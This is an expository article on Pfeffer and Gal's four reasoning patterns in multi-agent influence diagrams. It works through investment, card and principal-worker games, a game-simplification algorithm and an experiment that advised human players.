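# Reasoning patterns in multi-agent influence diagrams: Pfeffer and Gal's account of why a decision matters to an agent

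## Before 2007: games drawn as graphs

In game theory, a reasoning pattern is a kind of reason an agent can have for preferring one action to another. In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) drew games as graphs and matched each kind of reason to a pattern of paths. They proved that four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision. The proof assumes that no agent varies its action with information that makes no difference to its own payoff.

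A game, in the economists' sense used here, is a situation where several agents (people, firms, programs) choose actions, and what each one gets may depend on what the others do.

### One decision-maker, then several

Decision analysts developed the influence diagram in the mid-1970s as a compact drawing of one person's decision under uncertainty. It is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Chance nodes represent things the decision-maker does not choose, such as the weather; decision nodes represent choices; and utility nodes represent numerical payoffs. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) describes solving the diagram as deriving an optimal policy, with a decision rule for each decision node.

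*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version 2003) extended influence diagrams to several agents. In a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent, while chance nodes belong to none.

Their introductory example is a feud between two neighbors, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build a patio, which would be worth more to her with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, whose visit makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but unable to check the tree's health directly.

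An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the value at the arrow's tail affects the value at its head. An arrow into a decision node, called an information edge, means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it decides. In the feud, an information edge runs from the tree's sickness to Bob's decision about the doctor, but none runs from Alice's poisoning to that decision. A decision rule gives each action a probability for every combination of values that the agent might observe when making that decision. A strategy is one rule for each of an agent's decisions, and a strategy profile is one strategy for each agent.

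The older way to draw a game is as a tree that branches at every choice and every chance event. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) draws a hiring game both as a tree and as a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID). A worker, who is hard-working or lazy by temperament, decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system sees only whether the worker went, and decides whether to offer a job. In the tree, the system's decision takes up four nodes, with dotted lines between those the system cannot tell apart. In the MAID, it takes up one node with one information edge. No edge runs from temperament to the hiring decision, because the system cannot observe temperament, and none runs from the university decision to the company's utility, because the company does not value degrees in themselves. The tree contains the same facts,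 but a reader has to work them out from its dotted lines and payoffs.

A graph specifies a game only when combined with probabilities at its chance nodes and payoff functions at its utility nodes, so indefinitely many games can share the same graph. Milch and Koller (2008) call the graph the skeleton, and the probabilities and payoff functions its parameters, in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, a paper mainly about which information edges an analyst can safely delete.

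### An investment game

In a small example game, a project C is good or bad, each with probability 0.5. Agent B decides whether to invest without knowing which it is. If B invests, it gets 1 if the project is good and −2 if it is bad. If B stays out, it gets 0. Agent A, who might be a broker on commission, gets 1 if B invests and 0 otherwise. A has no decision to make yet.

The graph has four nodes: the chance node C, B's decision node $D_B$, and the utility nodes $U_A$ and $U_B$. Arrows run from C to $U_B$ and from $D_B$ to both $U_A$ and $U_B$. No arrow enters $D_B$ because B observes nothing before it decides.

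Once every decision node has a rule, the MAID turns into an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph that defines a probability for every combination of values at its nodes. That joint probability is a product with one factor per node:

$$P^{\sigma}(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P^{\sigma}(v_k\mid \mathrm{pa}_k)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strategy profile, and $\mathrm{pa}_k$ is the values of node $k$'s parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The description of the game gives the factor at a chance node, and the agent's decision rule gives it at a decision node. At a utility node, the factor is 1 if $v_k$ is the payoff that the parents' values determine, and 0 otherwise. So if B invests with probability $p$, then the probability that the project is good, B invests, and both agents get 1 is $0.5 \times p \times 1 \times 1$.

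An agent's expected utility weights each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results over all of that agent's utility nodes:

$$EU_i(\sigma)=\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}_i}\;\sum_{u}u\,P^{\sigma}(U=u)$$

For B this comes to $p\,(0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-2))=-0.5p$. Investing for certain gives B an expected utility of −0.5 and staying out gives 0, so B stays out. A's expected utility is $p$, so A also gets 0.

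A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep to theirs. In symbols, $EU_i(\sigma)\ge EU_i(\sigma_{-i},\sigma'_i)$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma'_i$, where $\sigma_{-i}$ means the strategies of everyone except $i$. Only B makes a decision in the investment game, so the equilibrium is B's best choice, $p=0$. Every MAID has at least one equilibrium if agents have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they did or knew earlier. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, examines forgetful agents, for whom an equilibrium in decision rules may not exist.

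Adding one information edge, from C to $D_B$, lets B see the project's quality before deciding. B then invests exactly when the project is good. Expected utility rises from 0 to 0.5 for both A and B, although the payoffs and probabilities that define the game have not changed.

### Blocked paths

Much of what we can learn about a game from its graph depends on whether, given what an agent has already observed, learning about one node can change what the agent should believe about another. This can happen only if a path connects the two nodes, and the path can follow arrows forwards or backwards. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard rule for when observations block a path. Whether they block it depends on how the arrows meet at the nodes in between.

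In a chain, the arrows all point the same way, as in Poison → Sick → Dead. Poisoning makes the tree sick, and sickness may kill it. Bob can see whether the tree is sick. Once he knows that, finding out whether Alice poisoned it would not help him predict whether it will die, so observing the middle node blocks the chain.

In a fork, the middle node has arrows to both of the others. If two surveyors report independently on project C, the graph contains Report 1 ← C → Report 2. A glowing report from one surveyor makes a glowing report from the other more likely, but not for someone who already knows C. Observing the middle node again blocks the path.

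The rule reverses at a collider, a node where two arrows meet. Suppose that either a bad project or a recession can bankrupt a firm: Project → Bankruptcy ← Recession. If the project's quality is unrelated to the economy, learning about one gives no information about the other, and the path is blocked as long as nobody observes the collider. But for someone who knows that the firm went bankrupt, learning that there was no recession makes a bad project much more likely. Observing the collider opens the path, and so does observing anything downstream of it, such as a newspaper story about the bankruptcy.

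A single blockage blocks a whole path. If a set of observed nodes blocks every path between two other nodes, it "d-separates" them, and they are independent given those observations, whatever the game's parameters. If any path stays open, the two nodes are dependent for at least some choice of parameters, though not necessarily for the game's actual ones.

Three further terms describe a path by its direction. A directed path follows the arrows all the way. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying Reasoning Patterns in Games*, define a back-door path as one whose first edge comes into the starting node; a front-door path begins with an edge going out. The investment game has all of these once B can see the project's quality:

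- $D_B$ → $U_B$ is a directed path. B's action affects B's payoff.
- $D_B$ ← C → $U_B$ is a back-door path. B's action and B's payoff go together partly because both depend on C.
- $D_B$ → $U_B$ ← C is a front-door path with a collider on it, which Antos and Pfeffer call indirect.

The indirect path is the least intuitive. B's action affects how much an onlooker who sees B's payoff can learn about the project's quality, even though it doesn't affect the quality itself. In the original version, where B decides without knowing the quality, if B invests, the payoff of 1 or −2 reveals the quality. If B stays out, the payoff is 0 whatever the quality, so the onlooker learns nothing from it.

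### Which decisions matter

Koller and Milch wanted the graph mainly to compute equilibria faster. Computing an equilibrium is hard in general. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that the problem is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Specific games can have structure that makes them easier, and Koller and Milch looked for it in what they named strategic relevance. Decision A strategically relies on decision B if changing the rule at B, with all else fixed, can make a best rule at A no longer best.

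In the feud over the tree, Bob's decision about the doctor relies on neither of Alice's. He does not need to guess whether she poisoned the tree, because he sees the sickness, and seeing it blocks the chain from poison to death. Alice's decision about the patio relies on Bob's rule, since a visit from the doctor is a clue to the tree's health only if she knows when Bob would call one. Her decision about the poison relies on both of the others. An analyst can therefore solve the game one decision at a time, in the order doctor, patio, poison.

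The savings can be large. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, landowners along a new road decide in turn what to build, and each cares about the neighboring plots. With four owners and three types of building, the standard table, which lists every combination of the owners' complete plans, has more than $10^{27}$ entries. Koller and Milch's method breaks the game into pairs of owners who face each other across the road, and it solved a version with 34 owners in under an hour and a half. But a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the game tree when the available choices depend heavily on what happened earlier.

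Strategic relevance does not settle whether a decision matters to the agent who makes it. Bob's call to the tree doctor relies on no other decision, and it plainly matters to him. Nor does an equilibrium explain much, even when someone has computed it. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, work out a baseball game in which Alice, whose team is batting, can order a runner to steal a base, and Bob can order a pitch that makes the runner easier to catch. In equilibrium Alice orders a steal with probability 0.2 when her team leads and 0.8 when Bob's does. Those are the right numbers, but a manager who asked why would get no answer from them. (The paper's own subject is a related one: it links several MAIDs into a network so that agents can hold different beliefs about the game and about each other.)

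Pfeffer later made this complaint explicitly, with Dimitrios Antos. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (2008), they wrote that game-solving algorithms usually fail to explain how equilibria come about. In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (2011), they added that a game often has many equilibria, with no principled way to select one, and that the mathematics leaves the actual decision-maker "out of the loop."

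Pfeffer and Gal's question was more basic than which action is best. They asked when an agent has any reason to care which action it takes. In the notation of *Identifying Reasoning Patterns in Games*, slightly adapted, a decision node $D$ of agent $i$ is *motivated* if there are two actions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and some combination $q$ of values that the agent might observe at $D$, such that

$$EU_i(d_1\mid q,\sigma_{-i})\neq EU_i(d_2\mid q,\sigma_{-i})$$

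A decision is motivated if, for even one possible observation, two actions differ in expected utility by any amount. B's decision in the investment game is motivated because investing has an expected utility of −0.5 and staying out has 0. If the loss on a bad project were −1 instead of −2, investing would also have an expected utility of 0, and B's decision would be unmotivated even though the graph is identical. If B could then see the project's quality, the decision would be motivated again, because B would gain 1 by investing in a project it knows to be good. So no graph can guarantee that a decision is motivated, though a graph might rule it out.

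Whether a decision is motivated also depends on the other agents' strategies, which complicates the definition. Suppose A now has a decision, which is to send B a message that affects nothing else, and A knows no more about the project than B does. If B stays out whatever it hears, A has no reason to prefer one message to another. But if B invests on hearing "yes" and stays out on hearing "no," A gets 1 for one message and 0 for the other. A's decision is then motivated, even though the message carries no information about the project and B has nothing to gain by heeding it. Pfeffer and Gal therefore had to settle which strategies to allow the other agents before they could list the reasons for caring about a decision.

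## 2007: the four patterns and the theorem

Pfeffer and Gal presented their four reasoning patterns at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in July 2007. Their proof needs a restriction on strategies, and the reason is easier to see once the patterns are clear.

A year later, Antos and Pfeffer's *Identifying Reasoning Patterns in Games* turned the four definitions into tests that a computer can run on a graph. In those tests, every pattern starts from a decision by some agent A, and all but one also involve a later decision, usually by another agent B.

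The investment game can illustrate all four patterns if A also has a decision, $D_A$. As before, if B invests in project C, it gains 1 or loses 2 with equal probability, so by default B does not invest. Except in the signaling example, A gets 1 if B invests and 0 if not.

### Direct effect

Suppose A can collect a fee of 0.2 from an outside party, whatever B does. A is 0.2 better off if it takes the fee, so its decision is motivated.

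This pattern requires a directed path from $D_A$ to one of A's utility nodes, with no other decision along it. Here the path is a single edge, $D_A$ → $U_A$, but it can also run through chance nodes. In the feud between neighbors, Alice's poison has a direct effect on her ocean view, although the tree has to sicken and die first.

In the other patterns, A's action affects A's payoff by way of B's choice. They share two conditions. A directed path with no decisions on it must lead from $D_A$ to $D_B$, so that A's action can change what B observes. And a directed path must lead from $D_B$ to A's utility, so that A has a stake in what B does. If that second path passes through further decisions, each of them must be *effective*, meaning that it takes part in at least one reasoning pattern itself. (The definition is circular. Antos and Pfeffer's program gets around this by treating every decision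 as effective at first and then striking out those that fail.)

B also needs a reason to respond to what A does. Another path, from $D_A$ to B's utility, provides that reason, and its route differs between patterns.

### Manipulation

Suppose A can grant B a subsidy of 1 for investing. The money comes from a public fund, so the grant costs A nothing, and B knows about it before deciding. With the subsidy, investing gives B a utility of 2 if the project is good and −1 if it is bad, for an expected utility of 0.5. B invests, and A gets 1 instead of 0.

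Manipulation requires A to change what B's options are worth, so the extra path must be a directed path from $D_A$ to $U_B$ that does not go through $D_B$. If it could go through $D_B$, the condition would rule out very little, because the path $D_A$ → $D_B$ → $U_B$ exists in any game where B sees A's action and B's own action affects B's utility.

The definition of manipulation does not require trickery, although the word suggests it. B knows all about the subsidy and gains from it. Manipulation can also occur alongside other patterns. If A had to pay 0.3 of the subsidy, its decision would also have a direct effect, and A would weigh a cost of 0.3 against a gain of 1.

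### Signaling

Now A sees whether the project is good and can report "good" or "bad" to B, truthfully or not. A's utility also changes to 1 if B invests in a good project, −1 if B invests in a bad one, and 0 if B stays out. If A tells the truth and B believes it, B invests only in good projects, which raises both agents' expected utility from 0 to 0.5. A has no reason to lie, since either lie would lower its utility by 1.

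The extra path is a back-door path, $D_A$ ← C → $U_B$. A knows the project's quality and reports accordingly, so the report is evidence of the quality even though it does not change it. The path has to stay open given whatever else B observes. If B could observe the quality directly, that observation would block the path, and B would learn nothing more about the quality from A's report.

Signaling also requires the shared variable to affect A's utility by some route other than A's own report. In this example, that route is the edge C → $U_A$. Suppose instead that A gets its old commission of 1 for any investment, good or bad. If B believed A's reports, A would report "good" every time, so B has no reason to believe them.

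Antos and Pfeffer's printed pseudocode for the test starts the back-door path at an ancestor of $D_A$ (a node with a directed path to $D_A$), not at $D_A$ itself. Read literally, it would find no signaling in this game. The only ancestor is C, and no arrow enters C, so no back-door path can start there. Their verbal description, in which A has information valuable to B and chooses an action to communicate it, fits a path that starts at $D_A$ and turns at the shared variable.

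### Revealing-denying

Suppose A is on commission again and does not know the project's quality. A decides whether B sees the result of an accurate test. A new chance node T represents what B sees, which is "good," "bad" or nothing. Arrows run into T from $D_A$ and C, and an information edge runs from T to $D_B$.

The extra path is now $D_A$ → T ← C → $U_B$. It is a front-door path, and the collider at T is open because B observes T. A's action is unrelated to the project's quality, but it changes how much B can learn about that quality.

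Whether A wants B to learn more depends on what B would do otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that the project is good. Without the test, B's expected utility from investing is $p-2(1-p)$, so B invests if $p$ is above 2/3 and stays out if it is below. With the test, B invests exactly when the project is good, which happens with probability $p$. The test therefore changes A's expected utility by

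$$\Delta EU_A=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } p<2/3\\ p-1 & \text{if } p>2/3\end{cases}$$

At $p=0.5$, allowing the test raises A's expected utility from 0 to 0.5. At $p=0.8$, B would invest without the test, so allowing it lowers A's expected utility from 1 to 0.8. A broker who expects buyers to be pessimistic should pay for an inspection, and one who expects them to be optimistic should try to prevent it. The paths are the same in both cases, so revealing and denying count as one pattern.

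### One decision, several patterns

Most decisions in realistic games involve more than one pattern. Antos and Pfeffer give the example of a principal who hires an agent for two tasks in succession. Each time, the principal offers a price and the agent chooses high or low effort. A good agent prefers to work hard and a bad one prefers not to, but the principal cannot tell which kind it has hired. It knows only the agent's reputation score (high, medium or low), which may change after the first task.

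All four decisions have a direct effect. The principal's first offer also takes part in every other pattern:

- It is manipulation, because a higher price makes high effort more attractive to the agent. This is an ordinary wage, openly offered.
- It signals the agent's current reputation. An agent who believes its reputation is low may see hard work as a lost cause, and one who believes it is high may coast. If the score is medium, the principal wants the agent to know.
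- It is revealing-denying, because the price affects how much the principal will learn. A very high offer may get high effort from good and bad agents alike, and so teach the principal little. A moderate offer risks poor work on the first task but tells the principal more about whom it is dealing with before it makes the second offer.

In the last case, the same agent reveals the information and uses it. Revealing-denying then amounts to exploration, where a decision-maker gives up something now to choose better later.

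The hired agent's effort on the first task likewise signals its type. It is also manipulation, because a bad agent can work hard at first to win a high price for the second task and then slack off. Antos and Pfeffer call this "milking" one's reputation. Manipulation therefore includes both an honest wage and a deception. The search finds only the paths, and Antos and Pfeffer supplied the explanations themselves.

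### Well-distinguishing strategies

If agents may use any strategy, the four patterns do not cover every case. One counterexample is the earlier game in which A's message matters to A only because B follows it, although A knows no more about the project than B does. If B's loss on a bad project is 1 instead of 2, investing and staying out are equally good for B. Neither agent can then gain by deviating, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

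Yet none of the four patterns is present. The message affects A's utility only through B's decision, which rules out direct effect, and the same is true of B's utility, which rules out manipulation. A has observed nothing that it could signal, and there is no collider for revealing-denying. A cares about its message only because B has chosen to act on it, even though the message makes no difference to B's payoff.

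Pfeffer and Gal excluded such behavior with what they called well-distinguishing (WD) strategies, in which "all the distinctions an agent makes really make a difference." An agent who plays a WD strategy acts differently on two observations only if the difference between them matters to its own utility. B's strategy of following the message fails this requirement.

An honest strategy can fail it too. Suppose again that a bad project loses 2, and that an analyst on a fixed salary sees the project's quality and writes a report. A, who is on commission and does not know the quality, decides whether to forward the report to B. If the analyst happens to tell the truth and B relies on the report, forwarding it raises A's expected utility from 0 to 0.5. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since the analyst loses nothing by telling the truth.

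A has a reason to forward the report, and the graph contains a structure very like revealing-denying. But the path from A's decision to B's utility runs back through the analyst's decision, which is not effective because nothing the analyst writes can change the analyst's pay. So A's decision is motivated without taking part in any pattern. Under WD strategies the problem disappears, though the example becomes less realistic. The analyst may not vary the report with the project's quality, because that quality makes no difference to the analyst's salary. The report is therefore uninformative, and A has no reason to care whether B gets it.

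Antos and Pfeffer considered the WD assumption reasonable for computational agents, but they were unsure whether people ignore information that has no effect on their utility. Many people tell the truth even when they gain nothing by it. A modeler who believes that the analyst is honest can include that honesty in the payoffs. If an accurate report is worth even 0.01 to the analyst, writing it has a direct effect, so the analyst's decision is effective and A's decision becomes a case of revealing-denying.

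### Why the list is complete

Pfeffer and Gal showed that at least one Nash equilibrium always consists of WD strategies, so the restriction never excludes every equilibrium of a game. In one such equilibrium of the game with the analyst, the analyst writes the same report every time and B stays out. A and B both do worse in it than in the truthful equilibrium, which the restriction excludes.

An agent can ignore information that has no bearing on its own payoff without lowering that payoff, so an equilibrium of this kind is plausible. This doesn't prove that one exists, because the other agents' best replies can change when one agent stops responding to something.

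Their main theorem is that if all agents play WD strategies, every motivated decision is effective. Equivalently, if a decision is part of none of the four patterns, the agent's choice does not affect its expected utility.

The path conditions suggest why this is so. Suppose A's decision is motivated. With everyone's decision rules held fixed, A's action can change A's payoff only along a directed path from $D_A$ to $U_A$. If one of these paths has no other decision on it, the pattern is direct effect.

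If every such path passes through another decision, let $D_B$ be the first one on a path that carries some of the influence. B's action must then vary with something that A's action changed, and because B plays a WD strategy, that thing must make a difference to B's utility. So, given what B observes, an open path must connect A's action to $U_B$ without relying on B's own choice.

Such a path can take only three forms. If its first edge leaves $D_A$ and it follows the arrows to $U_B$, the pattern is manipulation. If its first edge leaves $D_A$ but the path later turns against the arrows, it has a collider at the turning point, and the pattern is revealing-denying. Otherwise, its first edge enters $D_A$, making it a back-door path. A's action is then evidence about something A has observed, which requires A to vary its action with that observation. Because A plays a WD strategy, the observation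 must also matter to A, which is the extra condition in the definition of signaling.

The same reasoning explains why the paths may pass only through effective decisions. If an agent plays a WD strategy and has no stake in a decision, it does not vary that decision with anything it observes, so neither influence nor information can pass through that decision.

### When a pattern makes no difference

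Pfeffer and Gal also proved a partial converse. Whenever one of the four patterns holds in a graph, the agent cares about its decision under at least some probabilities and payoffs.

In a particular game, though, the paths for a pattern may be present without giving the agent a reason to care. For manipulation, if the largest subsidy A can offer is 0.4, investing still has an expected utility of −0.1 for B. B stays out with or without the subsidy, so A has no reason to grant it. For revealing-denying, a test that is right only 60 percent of the time would not persuade B to invest when $p=0.5$, because even after a favorable result, investing would have an expected utility of $0.6-0.8=-0.2$. A then has no reason to care whether B sees the result.

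With signaling, even the payoffs and probabilities may not determine whether a decision is motivated. In the example where A and B both want to avoid bad projects, it is an equilibrium for A to report truthfully and B to believe the report. It is also an equilibrium for A to say "good" whatever it sees and for B to ignore A and stay out. B learns nothing from a report that never varies, and A cannot gain by changing a report that B ignores. Both agents play WD strategies. A's decision is motivated in the first equilibrium but not in the second.

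If the agents' interests conflict completely, the informative equilibrium no longer exists. Antos and Pfeffer point out that in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, a selfish agent has no reason to signal anything its opponent wants to know, and the opponent has no reason to believe such a signal. Suppose A loses 1 when B invests in a good project and gains 2 when B invests in a bad one. The project's quality matters to both, so the graph still contains every path that signaling requires. But A would recommend only bad projects, and B, knowing this, would not invest whatever A said.

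## 2008 to 2011: simplifying games and advising people

Because of Pfeffer and Gal's theorem, anyone computing an equilibrium can first fill in a decision that has no reasoning pattern, then solve a smaller game. Antos and Pfeffer built an algorithm on this idea in 2008. A year later they used the patterns to advise people.

### Simplifying a game

The algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. It tests each decision for the four patterns. A decision that has none becomes a chance node where every action is equally likely, and the algorithm deletes the information edges into it. This can break patterns that ran through that decision, so the tests repeat until nothing changes.
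2. It deletes information edges that are of no use to the agent who receives them, using a test from Milch and Koller. An edge from X to a decision is irrelevant if the agent's action and its other observations d-separate X from the agent's utility.

It stops when a full pass through both phases changes nothing.

The second phase has to handle circular dependencies. In one of Milch and Koller's examples, a movie star wants to avoid a robot fan, and the robot wants to eat wherever the star eats. Both can see which of two restaurants has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. The star can't safely ignore the sign while the robot might use it to choose a restaurant, and the robot can't safely ignore it while the star might do the same. A program that considers one edge at a time therefore deletes neither of the edges from the sign to their decisions.

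Milch and Koller solve this by deleting every information edge first and then restoring the ones that an agent could use. Here neither edge is restored, because a sign doesn't help if the other party ignores it. The method also works on a version of their road game in which each landowner sees everything built further north. Deleting edges one at a time removes none of them in that game, but starting from no edges leaves each owner with at most three things to observe: the suitability of their own land and the two nearest plots to the north. An owner then has at most 27 combinations to consider, whereas an owner in the tenth row would otherwise have $3^{19}$, more than a billion.

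For a game with $D$ decisions, $N$ nodes and $E$ edges, Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm takes time of order $D^2N^2E$. Doubling all three numbers multiplies this bound by 32, whereas the time needed to compute an equilibrium can grow exponentially. Antos and Pfeffer did not know how much the algorithm would save in a typical game, partly because it is hard to say what a typical game is, but it is fast enough to run even when it saves nothing.

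They also argued that the order in which the algorithm examines decisions and edges does not affect the result. Their proof relies on a lemma that deleting an edge never creates a pattern, which is too broad as stated. In the investment game, A's report cannot signal the project's quality if B already sees it, but deleting the edge that lets B see it would create a signaling pattern. The algorithm would not delete that edge, because the quality matters to B's payoff. Order independence requires only the narrower claim that the deletions the algorithm makes never give a decision its first pattern.

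The main guarantee is that every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, once each eliminated decision is filled in with a uniformly random choice of action. This holds because an agent with no reason to prefer any action does no worse by choosing at random, and the removed observations would not help the agents who still have decisions to make.

That last step requires that an agent's own decisions not rely on one another in a circle, a condition that appears in Milch and Koller's proof but is not mentioned in Antos and Pfeffer's theorem. Suppose the movie star dines out on two nights. The star wants to avoid the robot on the first night and, less urgently, to pick the same restaurant both times, but will forget the first choice by the second night. Unlike the robot, the star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team. By going there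 both nights, the star can make the same choice twice without being predictable. Using the information on only one night gains nothing, so the algorithm deletes the edges from it to both decisions. In the reduced game the star picks at random each night, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

### A card game

The example in Antos and Pfeffer's short 2008 paper has three players, A, B and C. A card J is high, medium or low with equal probability. A and C see it, and each shows B one of the words "high," "medium" and "low," truthfully or not. B then guesses the card and wins $30 if the guess is right. A gets $10 if B guesses high, $5 for medium and $1 for low, whatever the card is. C gets $30 if its word differs from B's guess. The card, the two words and the guess each have three possible values, so the game tree has $3^4=81$ leaves.

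Antos and Pfeffer explain the simplification step by step. A's payoff does not depend on the card, so A has no reason to vary its word with the card, and B will ignore A. That leaves C with no reason to look at the card either, so B will ignore C too.

The first step is too quick. The card can affect A's payoff through C, along the path J → C → $D_B$ → $U_A$ (writing A and C for those players' decisions). Together with the back-door path A ← J → $U_B$, this gives A's decision a signaling pattern. C's interest in the card depends on A in the same way, along J → A → $D_B$ → $U_C$. Each has a use for the card only because the other might use it. The decisions of B and C also have direct effects, so the first phase eliminates nobody. (Read literally, the printed signaling test would miss A's pattern and eliminate A at once, with the same final result.)

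The second phase breaks the circle because it starts with no information edges. A and C cannot use the card if nobody else responds to it, and B cannot use their words if those words are unrelated to the card. The phase therefore restores no edges, and on the next pass A's decision affects nothing and becomes a chance node. B is left guessing an unseen card and C trying to differ from B, which an analyst can solve as two trees of nine leaves each. With ten players like C, the original tree would have 1,594,323 leaves, and the reduced game would be 11 trees of nine leaves each.

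### Lost equilibria

The guarantee runs in only one direction, and the original game may have equilibria that the reduced game lacks. In the equilibrium that Antos and Pfeffer keep, everyone chooses at random. A expects $(10+5+1)/3=16/3$ dollars, B expects 10 and C expects 20. They contrast this with an equilibrium that they say the reduction loses, where A always says "high," B always guesses whatever A says, and C picks "medium" or "low." By the rules of the game this gives A, B and C payoffs of (10, 10, 30), so A and C are better off and B is no worse off. (The paper prints 17/3 for A in the first equilibrium and 20 for C in the second, but both figures appear to be slips.)

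The reduction effectively preserves this outcome. B has a one-in-three chance of being right whatever it guesses, so always guessing high is also an equilibrium strategy in the reduced game, with the same payoffs. The only difference is that B's guess no longer depends on what A says.

A different equilibrium does disappear. Suppose C says "medium" when the card is high, "low" when it is medium, and "high" when it is low. B works out the card from C's word and always guesses correctly, and C's word always differs from B's guess. The payoffs are (16/3, 30, 30), and nobody can gain by deviating. In the reduced game, B can never expect more than 10. WD strategies rule out this kind of help because C, like the honest analyst on a fixed salary, neither gains nor loses by giving it. C could say "medium" every time and still collect its $30.

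Sometimes the reduction eliminates the equilibrium that every agent likes best. In another of Milch and Koller's restaurant games, the star no longer minds the robot and just wants the best food. The robot knows which restaurant has it and wants to be where the star is. Ideally, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. But if the star is going to follow anyway, the robot would be equally happy picking at random, so the algorithm deletes the edge that gives the robot information about the food. Milch and Koller suggested testing whether *anyone* would care if an agent ignored a piece of information, but they left defining the test to future work.

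### Turning patterns into advice

An equilibrium may not be good advice, even when a computer can find one. Antos and Pfeffer, in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* (2009), noted that equilibrium players finished in the middle of the rankings in rock-paper-scissors tournaments. They also cited an experiment by Cason and Sharma in which people were reluctant to follow recommended strategies, even when they knew the other player's recommendation. Antos and Pfeffer decided to give people arguments and let them choose.

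Their test was a game between a principal and a worker. In each round, each player receives five random colored chips and cannot see the other's. The principal may give the worker any number of chips. The worker then moves across a board of colored squares toward a goal eight steps away, giving up a chip of the matching color for each step. Because the worker starts with only five chips, it can never reach the goal without help.

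The principal scores 50 points for each chip it keeps and 65 for each step the worker gets closer to the goal. The worker is equally likely to be a goal-lover or a chip-lover, and the principal does not know which. A goal-lover scores 20 points per step of progress and another 250 for reaching the goal. A chip-lover scores 20 for each chip left at the end. When the principal gives away a chip, it loses 50 points. It gains 65 if a goal-lover uses the chip to take one more step, and nothing if a chip-lover keeps it. The same pair plays repeated rounds, with a 10 percent chance of stopping after each.

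Antos and Pfeffer adapted the 2008 algorithm to list every pattern instead of stopping at the first, and ran it on the first four rounds. It found the same patterns each time:

- Both players' decisions have a direct effect on their own scores.
- The principal manipulates the worker, since extra chips let a goal-lover get closer to the goal.
- The worker signals its type to the principal for the next round. A goal-lover wants to be recognized, while a chip-lover may move a little to keep the principal in doubt.
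- The principal's transfer is revealing-denying, because some transfers teach it more than others about the worker's type. As in the two-task hiring game, this is exploration.

The graph shows that these reasons may exist but not how much each is worth, so Antos and Pfeffer gave each pattern a scoring function. It scores each available action using only the part of the game that the pattern covers. For direct effect, the score is the payoff the player can expect without anyone else's decision intervening. For manipulation, it is the expected gain from the other player's response, compared with a reference action such as giving no chips. For signaling and revealing-denying, it is the expected gain from changing someone's beliefs. A player cannot simply add the scores, because the patterns may cover overlapping parts of the game.

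A player could ask about a specific action, such as giving one blue chip and two green ones. The program gave a short explanation and a number for each relevant pattern, but never recommended a move. It also showed the principal the current probability that the worker was a goal-lover.

All these numbers depend on what the other player is likely to do. Antos and Pfeffer assumed that players think only about the current round and sometimes make mistakes. If an action $a$ has utility $\pi(a)$, its probability is

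$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda\pi(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda\pi(a')}}$$

With $\lambda=0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the player becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. Antos and Pfeffer chose $\lambda=0.5$ because it fitted people's behavior in a trial run. A short-sighted chip-lover that made no mistakes would never move, so a single step would convince the principal that it was facing a goal-lover. They presumably rescaled the scores before using the formula, because with a chip worth 20 points, a chip-lover would otherwise be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to stay put as to take any particular single step.

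### Did the advice help?

Eighteen people took part, in sessions of ten and eight, and half the people in each session could ask for advice. Antos and Pfeffer divided each person's average score in a role by the average for everyone in that role, then averaged these ratios across the roles the person had played. People who could ask for advice scored 1.19 and the others scored 0.87, a 37 percent difference that was statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

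Nine people per group is a small sample, and the participants played against one another, so their scores were not independent. The paper's introduction instead describes a comparison between people who actively used the advice and everyone else. That comparison would favor the advice if keener players were more likely to ask for it. Since the program both explained the patterns and calculated the principal's beliefs, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the calculations.

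Antos and Pfeffer also found that people without advice scored 11 percent higher against opponents who had none either. They concluded that a player is always better off using the advice, whether or not the opponent has it. Their own table of average raw scores, rearranged here, contradicts this:

| Player and opponent | Principal | Goal-lover | Chip-lover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advised, against advised | 297.5 | 20.5 | 130 |
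| Unadvised, against advised | 297.5 | 140 | 100 |
| Advised, against unadvised | 605 | 60.5 | 150 |
| Unadvised, against unadvised | 295 | 60 | 130 |

Chip-lovers did better with advice against both advised and unadvised principals. Principals did much better with advice against unadvised workers but no better against advised ones. For goal-lovers, advice made almost no difference against unadvised principals. Against advised principals, goal-lovers with advice scored an average of 20.5, about one step per round, while those without it scored 140. Advice did not make people better off overall. When both sides had it, principals and chip-lovers scored about the same as when neither did, and goal-lovers scored about a third as much.

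The table is hard to reconcile with the main result. Weighting every cell equally and normalizing as Antos and Pfeffer did gives 0.96 with advice and 1.04 without, which reverses the reported order. The true weights depend on how many games each cell covers, which the paper does not report.
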